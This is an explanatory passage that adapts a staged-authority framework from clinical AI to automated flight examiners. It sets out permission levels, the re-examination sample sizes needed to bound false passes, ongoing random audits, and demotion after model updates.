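An authority can expand an automated examiner's powers in stages, rather than banning it or letting it decide everything. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority for medical AI. A system first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally acts by itself within narrow limits and under supervision. It moves up only after performing reliably at the level below. Nobody has tested this framework yet, but it transfers easily to flight examiners.

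At the first level, the AI-based examiner would flag suspicious flights, and human examiners would decide every case. At the second, it would propose verdicts for the human examiners to confirm. At the third, it would approve routine flights on its own, but humans would still decide emergencies.

The authority can calculate how many passes to re-examine at each step. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of passes are false, it must re-examine 59 and find no false ones. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires nearly 3,000. A plan that allows one false pass needs about 470 re-examinations to meet the 1 per cent limit. The authority has to fix the plan in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good would repeat the mistake of stopping an audit at a convenient moment.

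Giving an examiner more permission also reduces the evidence people collect. If people judge all 10,000 flights, they will see a new fault that affects one flight in 1,000 about ten times. If they re-examine only 300 of those flights, they will most likely miss it. The authority should therefore keep some random re-examination at every level of permission and increase it when the candidates change.

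After an update, the examiner should return to a lower level. Nessler and colleagues point out that any change to a trained model can make it better or worse, and that only a new test can show which. If the developers release a new version every month and the authority needs three months to collect 299 re-examinations, the examiner will never qualify for the third level. The developers must release updates less often, or the authority must pay for more re-examination.
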